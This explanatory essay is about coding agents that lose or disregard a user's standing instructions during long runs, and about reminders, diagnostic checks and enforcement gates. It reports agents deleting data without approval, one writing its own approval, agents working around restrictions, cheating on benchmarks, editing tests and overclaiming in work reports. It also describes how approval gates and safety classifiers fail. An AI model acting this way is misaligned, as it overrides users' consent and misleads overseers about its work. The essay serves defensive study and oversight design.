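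Whether this trade is acceptable depends on the duty. An unnecessary look at the backup log doesn't affect the engineer, and an extra status message barely disturbs her if her phone is silent. Needless requests for approval are riskier, because she may stop reading them. A heartbeat for an agent like hers should therefore prompt it to check, and a separate rule should determine when to wake her.

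The to-do list had the opposite effect. Agents carried out about as many tasks on time with the list as without it, roughly 358 of 648, but their false alarms fell by a third. Writing down when each task was due seems to have helped them hold back when nothing was due, which is useful but doesn't reduce missed duties. Excluding Qwen3-8B, the list had a slightly higher average score than the optional heartbeat.

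Agents with the list also completed fewer of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, 37.5% compared with 44.6% without it. The list's design may partly explain this. It could hold only five entries, and agents had to keep the most urgent ones, which would tend to push out tasks for later days. Each entry also had to refer to its task by a menu number, and the benchmark reshuffled those numbers every day, so an entry from Monday could point to the wrong action on Tuesday. A list that stored tasks in plain words might have worked better.

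A due notice can improve an agent's performance. Zhao and Wu's separate store of intentions raised DeepSeek's score on the same week from 67.7% to 82.9%. The code passed on only the tasks that could be due, so the agent no longer had to infer from a general prompt that one of many tasks might need attention. The store also kept each task's text up to date, so the gain can't be attributed to the due notice alone.

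### Reminders in working coding agents

Claude Code already uses several of these ideas. According to Anthropic's documentation, it automatically reloads most of the material from the start of the session after compaction, including CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that users write for a project. It can also load certain rules only when the agent opens a matching file, so they arrive when relevant.

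For the engineer, moving her three duties from the first message into CLAUDE.md would work much like pinning. Classmethod's *I tried verifying all patterns of Claude Code's SessionStart hook* (2026), a hands-on test from a Japanese IT company, notes that instructions in CLAUDE.md survive compaction, but that the file can't include information that comes up as the agent works. After each compaction, the agent would still have the rule about failed backups but might forget the failure at 1:10.

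A record of the pending report is missing. The agent, or a program watching the backups, could add "backup of the orders table failed at 1:10, report when this stage ends" to a file that the harness reloads. This entry would resemble the blue dot more closely than a repeated rule does, because it would appear only after the event that created the duty. It would carry more information than the dot, since the agent might have lost the details as well.

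The check-in needs a timer to trigger it. OpenClaw's documentation describes heartbeats that give the agent a turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of login. It also describes an optional checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. A user guide, digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, shows how to give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for urgent messages and two hours for the calendar. Each heartbeat then includes only the items that are due.

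This replaces a general prompt to check with a notice that a specific task is due. If the engineer's check-in were set to a two-hour interval, the harness would compare the times and send the agent the request only when two hours had passed. The guide recommends heartbeats for checks that can run at approximate times, and cron, a standard job scheduler, when the timing has to be exact.

Even a reminder that fires on time may not reach a busy agent. In Hermes Agent, a heartbeat repeats one instruction at a chosen interval, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* specifies that the message arrives only when the session is idle. If the migration runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. without a pause, the agent won't get any reminders to check in until the work is over. To get reminders through sooner, the engineer would have to divide the job so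 that the agent stops between stages.

The duty to confirm poses a different problem, because its trigger is the agent's own next step. *OPRD* (2026) describes a way to time a reminder to that step, as part of a method for building and evaluating reminders for coding agents. The software lets the agent propose an action. If the action shows that a reminder is needed, the software discards that action, adds the reminder to the same context and has the agent choose again.

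In the migration example, this procedure would catch the command to delete the old orders table before it ran. The agent would then see a message that the engineer wants to approve every deletion, and could write to her instead. To avoid needless reminders, the software adds one only if the trigger is visible without knowing the correct solution, a program can check the desired response, and the reminder adds no new requirement.

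This kind of reminder restates the rule when it applies, so it could work even if compaction had removed the rule and the agent had not thought to ask. The agent still decides what to do next, and it could propose the same deletion again.

### Measured effects by type of failure

The table brings together the main results. The measures differ between studies, so the sizes of the effects are comparable only within a row.

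| Failure | Reminder | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction deleted the rule | Signal: prompt that marks incoming content but doesn't state the rule | Violations 43%, against 40% with no defence (Chen) |
| Compaction deleted the rule | Text: instruction restated once | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion fell from 30 to 13 of 100 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Compaction deleted the rule | Text: rule pinned and restored word for word | Violations fell from 30% to 0% (Chen) |
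| Compaction deleted the rule | Text: registry of lasting instructions | Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%, where guessing gives 50% (Wang and colleagues) |
| Rule still in the context, after a long gap | Text: rule repeated in the new request | Unsafe completions 1.0%, against 12.4% without it (Shen and colleagues) |
| Rule still in the context, with extra work | Text and signal: rule under a heading, plus a closing sentence | Compliance rose from 67–88% to 90–100%, but the prompts also dropped a writing task (Mittal) |
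| Rules still in the context, with extra work | Signal: closing sentence alone | Compliance rose by 1.7 to 5.8 points (Mittal) |
| Agent didn't notice the trigger | Signal: optional heartbeat | F1 rose from 60.0% to 65.1%, or from 62.6% to 64.1% without one small model (Liu and Gabriel) |
| Agent didn't notice the trigger | Signal: automatic heartbeat | F1 fell to 56.6–57.8%, and false alarms rose from 199 to 422–489 (Liu and Gabriel) |
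| Agent didn't notice the trigger | Text: to-do list kept by the agent | F1 rose to 62.8%, and false alarms fell to 134 (Liu and Gabriel) |
| Agent didn't notice the trigger | Text and due notice: store checked by code | F1 rose from 67.7% to 82.9% for DeepSeek (Zhao and Wu) |

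## How to tell a forgotten duty from a disregarded one

Suppose the engineer finds that the agent deleted the old orders table without asking her. If compaction had removed her rule, pinning it should prevent a repeat. If the agent could read the rule and went ahead because of the deadline, a reminder would add no new information. The list of commands looks the same in both cases, but she can tell them apart by checking whether the rule was in the context when the agent deleted the table, whether the agent can state the rule when she asks, and whether it mentioned the rule in its written reasoning before the deletion.

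### Was the duty in the context?

The engineer needs the exact text the harness sent to the model at the step when the agent deleted the table. A log of the whole session won't work, because it also includes messages the model could no longer see after compaction. If the agent missed the backup report instead, she has to look for both the rule and the line recording the failure.

A summary may keep a rule in different words, so Salle and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each rule was still there, showing it the original task and one summary at a time. The model had to search the whole summary, count a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it in some wording, and ignore the agent's conduct. A summary that restated the ban on internet access therefore counted as keeping the ban even if it also described a download.

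One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two sets of labels agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.96 for the three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as kept and the researcher as dropped, so a model judge probably misses some dropped rules.

If the rule was missing, the agent can't have read and overruled it at that step, but it may have broken it earlier. Salle and colleagues report that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first compaction, when all the rules were still in the context. They suggest that an agent already taking a forbidden shortcut has little incentive to restate the ban in its own summary. In that case, the agent would lose the rule because it had disregarded it. They didn't test this, but it gives the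 engineer a reason to check the order of events. If the agent deleted a table without asking before the summary dropped her rule, compaction can't explain that first deletion.

If the rule is still in the context, it wasn't lost, but the agent could have either forgotten or disregarded it. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, agents skipped protective steps even though the instruction was still in the context, about 6,000 tokens back.

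### Can the agent state it afterwards?

The red-screen researchers asked students to write down the rule at the end of the session. The engineer can question an agent more carefully by copying the record up to the moment before the deletion and adding her question to the copy, which leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic used this method in an assessment of its models' behaviour published in September 2026, cutting transcripts at chosen points and inserting a question from a human. The engineer can also put the same question to twenty fresh copies and count the answers. A psychologist can't do this, because asking a person about the rule once also reminds them of it.

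The question must be worded carefully, because "Did I tell you to ask before deleting tables?" contains the answer. Yue's question to her agent had the same flaw. She restated her instruction and asked whether the agent remembered it, and the agent replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. "Which of my instructions still apply?" reveals less. Anthropic found that a model often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one. Answers also varied with the supposed audience. In 13% of its answers, one model acknowledged that its actions might do real harm, compared with 27% when the question came with an assurance that no operator would read the reply.

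A correct answer shows that the agent could still retrieve the rule, but not that it connected the rule with the deletion. In TriggerBench, GPT-4o answered almost every direct question correctly but missed many of the moments when the same fact mattered. Asking the agent why it deleted the table is even less useful, because it has to construct an explanation from a record the engineer can read herself. In Anthropic's tests, a model asked several questions in a row sometimes contradicted itself.

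### Did its reasoning mention the duty?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent mentions before the deletion that the engineer wants to approve deletions, and then argues that she would rather sleep, it had not forgotten. Of the three checks, only reading this reasoning can give direct evidence of disregard.

An agent's written reasoning is much harder to interpret when it doesn't mention the rule. Anthropic acknowledges that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. An agent that never connected the rule with the deletion may therefore write the same thing as one that disregarded the rule without saying so.

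The reasons an agent writes down may not determine what it does. In one test, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model's actions might affect a real system. The model's reasoning then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before. So if the agent in the database job writes that the old tables are probably empty, showing it that they are full may change its reasoning but not its behaviour. Anthropic also looked for unwritten doubts with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but those tools can produce made-up explanations, and the company treats the results as inconclusive.

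The checks are more informative together:

| In the context? | Agent can state it? | In the reasoning beforehand? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Compaction removed the duty |
| Yes | No | No | The agent couldn't find the duty in a long record |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent didn't connect the duty with the moment, or set it aside without writing so |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with a wrong belief that it was satisfied | Misreading |
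| Yes | Yes | Yes, with a decision to go ahead anyway | Disregard |

The third row is the awkward one, because it covers both a failure that resembles human forgetting and one that doesn't.

### Rerunning the record with one change

The engineer can also edit a copy of the record and let the agent continue from it many times. If she adds her rule just before the deletion and the agent then asks her in most reruns, a reminder at that point would probably have worked. Chen tested GLM in a similar way, by putting a missing rule back into a summary.

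A result from Anthropic's September assessment shows why we can't conclude that the agent forgot. The researchers took transcripts in which a model was about to act harmfully and inserted a user message limiting it to the systems named in its task. They then counted how often the model stopped.

| Position of the message | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No message | 0% |
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
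| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Anthropic calls the message a reminder, but the original prompts never specified which systems were in scope, so the model had no such limit to forget. The company suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it is already on it. A timely message can evidently interrupt that momentum, at least for a turn or two. Because a reminder can work when forgetting was not the cause, its success doesn't show that the model forgot.

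Reruns have their own weaknesses. Anthropic used another model to simulate the tools' output, which may differ from what the real tools would have returned. The reruns also start in the middle of a transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may just continue what the model had done earlier.

### Agents that had the instruction and acted anyway

When Wang and colleagues restated the inbox instruction after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still contained a deletion. The instruction must still have been in the agent's context in those sessions, because the researchers stopped each one before a second compaction could occur. It may have been far back by then, but two of the failures they describe don't look like forgetting.

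In one case, the agent asked the user for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and then deleted eight emails. By asking, the agent showed some grasp that it needed approval, but it didn't wait for the answer. A reminder to "ask before deleting" might not have helped, since the agent did ask. The engineer would do better to write that the agent must not issue the command until her reply arrives.

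In the other case, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted one email. Perhaps it treated its own words as the user's, since both reach the model as text in the same context. Wang and colleagues don't establish the reason, and the record of one session couldn't prove it.

An agent can also misread what the user wrote. The scripted user had told the agent not to act "until I tell you to". After compaction, the user sent one of five phrases, including "Continue." and "Go on.", and the shorter ones don't specify what to continue. If the summary describes the job as deleting promotional emails, the agent could take "Continue" as the go-ahead it was waiting for. It would then be trying to obey the instruction while wrongly believing the user had given permission.

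The phrase alone doesn't seem enough to cause this. Before compaction, the scripted user also told the agent to keep going, and the agent deleted nothing in any session at that stage. But those earlier messages mentioned how many emails the agent had not yet listed, which pointed it back to the original job. The published results pool the five phrases, so they don't show whether "Continue." led to more deletions than "Please continue working through the rest of my inbox." A simple test would be to rerun the sessions with "Continue listing suggestions". If the deletions disappeared, clearer wording would be enough to fix the problem without a reminder of the rule.

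When an agent has just run into a limit, disregard is a more natural explanation than forgetting. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions it found into four categories, and in two of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction that blocks the agent's next step is about as timely as a reminder can be, so another reminder would probably add little. The agent may instead have mistaken the block for a technical fault to fix, without realizing that somebody didn't want it to proceed. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and a collection of examples is better evidence that agents work around restrictions than of how often they do.

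### Reports that leave out the fault

The backup report is also hard to judge because the agent can send it on time but leave out the failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reviews research on this kind of error, including work by Tang and colleagues, who found coding agents claiming actions they hadn't performed, success they hadn't achieved and wider coverage than they had managed. Tang and colleagues found these errors in conversations where a developer objected, so their method would miss any false report that the developer believed, or that an engineer was asleep and unable to object to.

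Experiments with a known right answer avoid that problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had review jobs that required them to read a set of files, and they left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review, contradicting its own context, or didn't disclose that it had left files unread. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects when they overclaimed than when they opened every file.

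Those two kinds of misleading report may have different causes. An agent that doesn't mention an unread file may never have noticed the gap, since an unopened file adds nothing to its context. An agent that claims to have read everything when its own record shows otherwise has made a false statement, but it may have either lost track of its work or disregarded the gap.

A small pilot in *Truthgate* (2026) had a much better result. The small model Qwen3.5-4B had to repair programs whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest repair could pass them all. It never hid the failure in 36 runs, so it is unlikely to hide such failures more than about 8% of the time. In 12 of those runs, the prompt told it to say so if the tests could not all pass, but it was just as open in the other 24.

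The pilot also shows how easily a researcher can mistake an open report for a lie. The first version of the prompt didn't forbid the agent to edit tests. With that version, a label based on actions alone marked nine runs as falsely finished, but in all nine the agent had changed the contradictory test and said so in its report.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gap between their results has many possible explanations. One is that a failing test puts an error message in the agent's context, while an unread file adds nothing to it. If that difference matters, the engineer's agent would be more likely to report a backup error it had seen than to admit that it had never opened the backup log.

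### A matched experiment for agents

An agent counterpart to the 2004 experiment would have to test every combination of interruptions and reminders while keeping context length constant. None of the agent studies described so far does this. The engineer's backup report suits such an experiment well, because the failure creates a duty that must wait until the stage ends.

In each run, the agent could work in a simulated database with one instruction at the start: if a backup fails and no retry succeeds, report it when the stage ends. At a fixed step, the backup program prints an error. The agent then keeps working until the stage ends and the next one is ready to begin. At that point, the context should be the same length in every run, say 20,000 tokens, because an effect of length could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of interruption.

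In a third of the runs, the agent would keep copying tables without interruption. In another third, the user would ask the agent halfway through to clear a disk-space warning on a different server, and the tool calls for that job would replace an equal amount of copying output. In the remaining runs, the harness would compact the record after the backup failed, and the agent would copy more tables until the context was back to 20,000 tokens. These runs would have more steps after the failure than the others, because researchers can't match both context length and number of steps. A few extra runs matched on steps would show whether the additional steps matter.

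Within each group, a third of the runs would have no reminder. Another third would have a bare signal, "1 item pending", attached to every tool result from the failure until the next stage began. The rest would have a full reminder in the same place: "The backup of the orders table failed. Report it when this stage ends." Like the blue dot, neither reminder would show that the stage had ended. Runs without a reminder should have a neutral line of equal length in its place, so that runs with a reminder don't have more tokens.

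If agents forget as people do, the unrelated job should make them report less often, and the signal should bring reporting back to its earlier rate. After compaction, the signal should help only if the summary kept enough for the agent to work out what was pending, while the full text should help even if the summary kept nothing. If agents given the full text still failed to report, forgetting would be a poor explanation. The researchers could then apply the three checks to a copy of each failed run. They should include every compacted run in the main comparison, even those whose summaries kept the duty, because selecting only the runs that lost it would make the compared groups differ in other ways.

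The scoring has to check both whether the agent sent the report and whether its content matches the simulated database's own record. Measuring false alarms requires separate runs in which the first backup fails but a retry succeeds before the stage ends. In these runs, the reminder would stay on, as it might if the harness had detected only the failure, and the agent should send nothing. A report sent before the end of the stage should count as a separate error, like a student pressing the slash key as soon as red appears.

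A standard measure from signal detection theory combines the two rates. If H is the share of due reports that the agent sends and F is the share of cases with nothing due in which it sends one anyway, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a signal raises H from 0.79 to 0.96 but also raises F from 0.02 to 0.20. Then d′ falls from 2.86 to 2.59. The agent sends more of the reports it should, yet it has become slightly worse at telling when a report is due.

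### How many runs it would take

The human result of interest is the interaction, which is the drop in success after an interruption without the dot, minus the drop with it:

δ = (0.94 − 0.79) − (0.94 − 0.96) = 0.17.

With n independent runs in each of the four cells, the variance of the estimated interaction is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the cells, where p is a cell's success rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the two-sided 5% level, δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

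n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σp(1 − p) / δ².

The four values of p(1 − p) are 0.0564, 0.1659, 0.0564 and 0.0384, which add up to 0.3171. So n = 7.84 × 0.3171 / 0.0289, or about 86 runs per cell and 344 in total. McDaniel and colleagues needed only 48 students partly because each student went through every kind of wait, so the researchers could compare each student's results across waits.

The inbox experiment leads to nearly the same number of runs per cell. Suppose that without compaction, agents never deleted an email, with or without a reminder. Part of this is an assumption, because Wang and colleagues didn't test a reminder without compaction. The four success rates would then be 1.00, 0.70, 1.00 and 0.87, the interaction would again be 0.17, and the formula would give about 88 runs per cell. The formula is a rough approximation when success rates are this close to 1.

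The full design pairs each kind of interruption with each kind of reminder, which gives nine cells and four interactions to test. Dividing the 5% significance level by four to allow for the extra tests raises the requirement to about 122 runs per cell, or roughly 1,100 in total, not counting the runs for false alarms. If the true interaction were half as large, the researchers would need about four times as many runs.

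These numbers also hold only if the runs are independent. Continuing several times from one summary takes less compute than running the agent up to compaction each time, but those continuations tend to succeed or fail together. With m continuations per summary and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five continuations per summary with a correlation of 0.5 would triple it, from 86 to 258 per cell.

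## Enforcing duties with software outside the model

A reminder still leaves the duty to the agent. The engineer can instead have the harness carry out the duty, or block the agent until it complies. A microwave oven has a similar device, called an interlock, that cuts the power when the door opens, so nobody has to remember to switch the oven off. An interlock on table deletions would work whether the agent had lost the engineer's rule, overlooked it or decided to ignore it, so she wouldn't have to find out which.

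A mandatory checklist gives weaker protection. A surgical team that has to complete one before the first incision can't skip it, but someone can tick "allergies checked" without checking them. Software that requires a report from an agent has a similar weakness, because it can easily confirm that the report exists but not that it is true.

### What blocking can guarantee

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't depend on how dangerous the bad thing is. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives formal definitions of both. If a run of a program violates a safety property, there is a point after which nothing the program does can fix the violation. With a liveness property, however far the run has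 gone, some continuation could still satisfy it.

Three rules for the database job show the difference. Here x is a table, b is a failed backup, t is a time in minutes, and stage_end(b, t) means that the stage containing b ends at t.

| Rule | In symbols | When software can identify a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion without approval | delete(x, t) → approve(x, s) for some s < t | When the agent issues the command |
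| Report eventually | stage_end(b, t) → report(b, u) for some u ≥ t | Never |
| Report within ten minutes | stage_end(b, t) → report(b, u) for some u from t to t + 10 | Ten minutes after the stage ends |

If the agent tries to delete the old orders table without approval, the harness can refuse to run the command because it would break the first rule. The stage with the failed backup ends at 2:30, but under the second rule the agent could still send its report at six o'clock or even at noon, so there is no set time for the harness to step in. Under the third rule, the agent is in violation if it hasn't reported by 2:40.

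Detecting that a report is late doesn't get it sent, though. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that stop a program when its next step would break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. A deadline in seconds is a safety property they can't enforce, because time keeps passing after the program stops. They can enforce a deadline in steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

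Even then, the agent may comply by doing nothing. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose only permitted action after a customer pays is to deliver. The seller can obey this rule by never delivering, as long as they do nothing else. Likewise, an agent whose only permitted action after 2:30 is to send its report could sit idle until morning.

A harness can get around this limit by acting as well as blocking. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a system for checking an agent's effects before they take hold, notes that a monitor can enforce more properties if it can hold back an action and insert it later. For the backup report, the harness could read the backup program's log and message the engineer at 2:40 if the agent hasn't. Meeting the deadline would then depend on the harness, the log and the phone network rather than on the agent.

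Many duties combine both kinds of property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the duty to confirm with the engineer, the agent must not delete a table before she answers (safety), and it must eventually ask her (liveness). Blocking deletions guarantees only the first. If the agent never asks, the tables are safe but the job stays unfinished, so the gate should send her the question itself.

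### The approval gate

An approval gate is harness code that blocks an action until a person has approved it. In Claude Code, a user can build one with a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set point in the agent's work. Anthropic's documentation describes hooks that inspect a command before the tool call runs and can refuse it, in which case the agent receives the reason. The hook works even if compaction has removed the engineer's rule from the context, because the hook isn't stored there.

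*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules of this kind, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For the engineer, the trigger would be any database command, the check would be whether it deletes a table that isn't on her list of temporary ones, and the enforcement would be to ask her. When she exempts the temporary tables at eleven, she only has to change the list. In the paper's tests, such rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model identified 87% of the risky code.

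Stricter enforcement can prevent all violations. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that enforces rules about the order of actions in simulated customer service, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. The software checks each proposed tool call against the history of the run, discards any call that would break a rule and has the model try again. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

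The 100% compliance follows largely from the design, since the software lets through only calls that fit the rules. The share of tasks that the agents completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so enforcement didn't hinder the agents overall. But these gains were much smaller than the gains in compliance, which suggests that the agents often still failed the task when the software prevented a violation.

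A gate also has to match each approval to the right action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) starts with the rule that a destructive action needs prior approval, then explains that a more precise rule may have to tie the approval to a specific object and period of time. Otherwise, the engineer's consent to deleting one old table at midnight could count as consent to deleting another at four. Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or for the session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. For deletions, the engineer should give single approvals.

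The gate protects only against the actions it recognises. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of doing the same thing, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. A gate that relies on a list of commands can therefore easily miss one. The engineer would do better to run the agent under a database account that cannot delete tables, and to have a separate program delete each table once she approves. The database then enforces the limit however the agent phrases its request.

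Sorting actions automatically also produces errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered the share wrongly allowed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%.

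The gate can also break. By default, if a Claude Code hook crashes or times out, the tool call usually continues through the normal permission process. Anthropic's documentation explains how to make a failed hook block the call instead, and recommends the permission system over hooks' command filters for hard limits. The engineer should set the hook to block calls when it fails and, before she goes to bed, test the gate on a table she doesn't need.

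### Approval fatigue

A gate that catches every deletion still relies on the engineer's answer. People who approve many actions may stop reading the requests. This approval fatigue resembles the alert fatigue of hospital staff. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

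An experiment in the same report provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

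Fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early on. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and an engineer would probably take more care with her company's customer records. Anthropic was also using the results to support a change to its product. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is a reason to keep the number of approval requests low.

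Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions, however. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went too far, or 32% excluding a call to an airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Twelve of 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

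In a second group, a language model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested actions. Participants still approved 46% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, although they saw only about 11 prompts instead of 18. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants who chose "never" got no prompt for that type of action, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But it doesn't support the idea that people judge each prompt more strictly when they get fewer of them.

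Part of the problem may be what the prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often approval fails. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a reviewer may need information that the action doesn't contain. An engineer who sees only "Delete table orders_old?" can't know from the prompt that the backup of that table failed at 1:10. The gate could look this up and include it in the request.

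In Claude Code, a second model now does most of this reviewing. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier checks tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands used in the tester experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. The engineer's instructions for the migration mention deleting old tables, and a classifier could mistake that for consent too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so she should approve table deletions herself and leave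 routine commands to the classifier.

### A timer for the check-in

For the check-in, the harness needs a clock, the time of the last message that reached the engineer, and a way to pause the agent. If more than two hours have passed since that message, the harness blocks further tool calls until the agent sends a status message. Unlike a heartbeat, this timer prevents the agent from continuing to work without her knowledge.

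The pause comes after the check-in is late. A limit on steps, such as no more than 100 tool calls between messages, could stop the agent before it breaks the rule. But a command that copies a large table can run from 1:00 to 4:00 and count as one step. The timer would go off at 2:00, but stopping the command could leave a half-copied table. The harness should probably let the copy finish and then hold the next call.

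An easier solution is for the harness to send the status message itself. At two o'clock, it could report that the agent has copied 61% of the orders table and that the last command is still running. No model would have to remember the message, and a long command wouldn't delay it. But the engineer would miss anything the agent might have added, for example that the row counts looked wrong and it had decided to ignore them. The harness could therefore send the automatic message on time and ask the agent for comments when the agent is free.

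The timer can also pause the agent by mistake. If the messaging service fails at two, the harness may wrongly record a missed check-in. If it then pauses the agent at 2:10 and the engineer sleeps until six, the migration loses almost four of its eight hours.

### A report before the run can close

Since an agent's run normally ends, developers can treat "eventually" as "before the run ends". *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against procedures, uses this definition. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of a security agent that must resolve an incident ticket or pass it to the response team before finishing. Closing the run is an action, so a gate can enforce a duty to report by blocking that action until the agent has reported.

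Systems differ in what they do about a missing follow-up. Kamath and colleagues' software marks a run as an error if it ends with required actions outstanding, which alerts the developer but doesn't complete the actions. *Soteria* (2026) has the agent produce a plan and, before anything runs, checks that every route through the plan includes the required follow-ups. It checks again for unfinished ones when the task is complete. One of its test rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, which a system that only blocks actions can't ensure.

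On Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, agents using *Soteria* completed 9.3 to 18.6% of tasks without breaking any rule. The strongest agent without safeguards completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation. Planning therefore removed the violations with little or no loss in tasks completed acceptably, although all these success rates are low. Planning cost more than the alternatives in customer-service conversations, because the system made a new plan after each customer message.

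In Claude Code, a hook can run when the agent finishes responding and send it back to work if a report is missing. If the hook does this eight times in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code ends the turn anyway to avoid an endless loop. Another hook can prevent the agent from marking a task as completed. If each stage of the migration is a separate task, this hook could require the backup report at 2:30 instead of at the end of the night.

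Neither hook runs if the agent never reaches the step that triggers it. The finishing hook doesn't run when an error in the connection to the model ends the turn, and the other doesn't run when the agent starts the next stage without marking the last one complete. The option to block on failure has no effect on either hook. A separate program should therefore watch for runs that end or stop producing output while a report is outstanding.

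The gate also has to detect when a report is due, and it shouldn't rely on the agent for this. The backup program's log is a better source because it records the 1:10 failure even if compaction removes it from the agent's context. A gate that accepts any message would accept an empty report such as "Stage complete, no issues", so the gate can use the log to require that the report name every backup that failed without a successful retry. The gate can't easily check whether the agent's explanation of the failure is honest, so the engineer should also get the log entry.

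### Needless stops

Each added check can stop a run for no good reason. *LoopSkill* (2026) tested a strict system for coding agents with a reviewer, a heartbeat and reports in a fixed format. No run reached final approval within the 30-minute limit. The models had to get field names, identifiers and report paths exactly right, and a mistake in any of them could hold up the run. The system made it easier to see where each run had stopped, but the experiment didn't show that it improved the code.

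Even a low rate of false blocks can interrupt a long run. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about two in a run of 500. Normally, the agent tries another approach. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks a person. If the agent is running in a mode with nobody to ask, the process ends, which could leave the engineer's overnight migration unfinished.

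Holding only the risky action can reduce the damage. *Kairos* sets aside changes to stored data and checks them before they become final, while the agent continues working. The engineer's harness could collect the proposed deletions, let the agent go on copying tables and give her a single list in the morning, with each table's backup status beside its name. This works only if the new database doesn't need the disk space the old tables occupy. Otherwise the harness will have to wake her, so she should check the space before she goes to bed.
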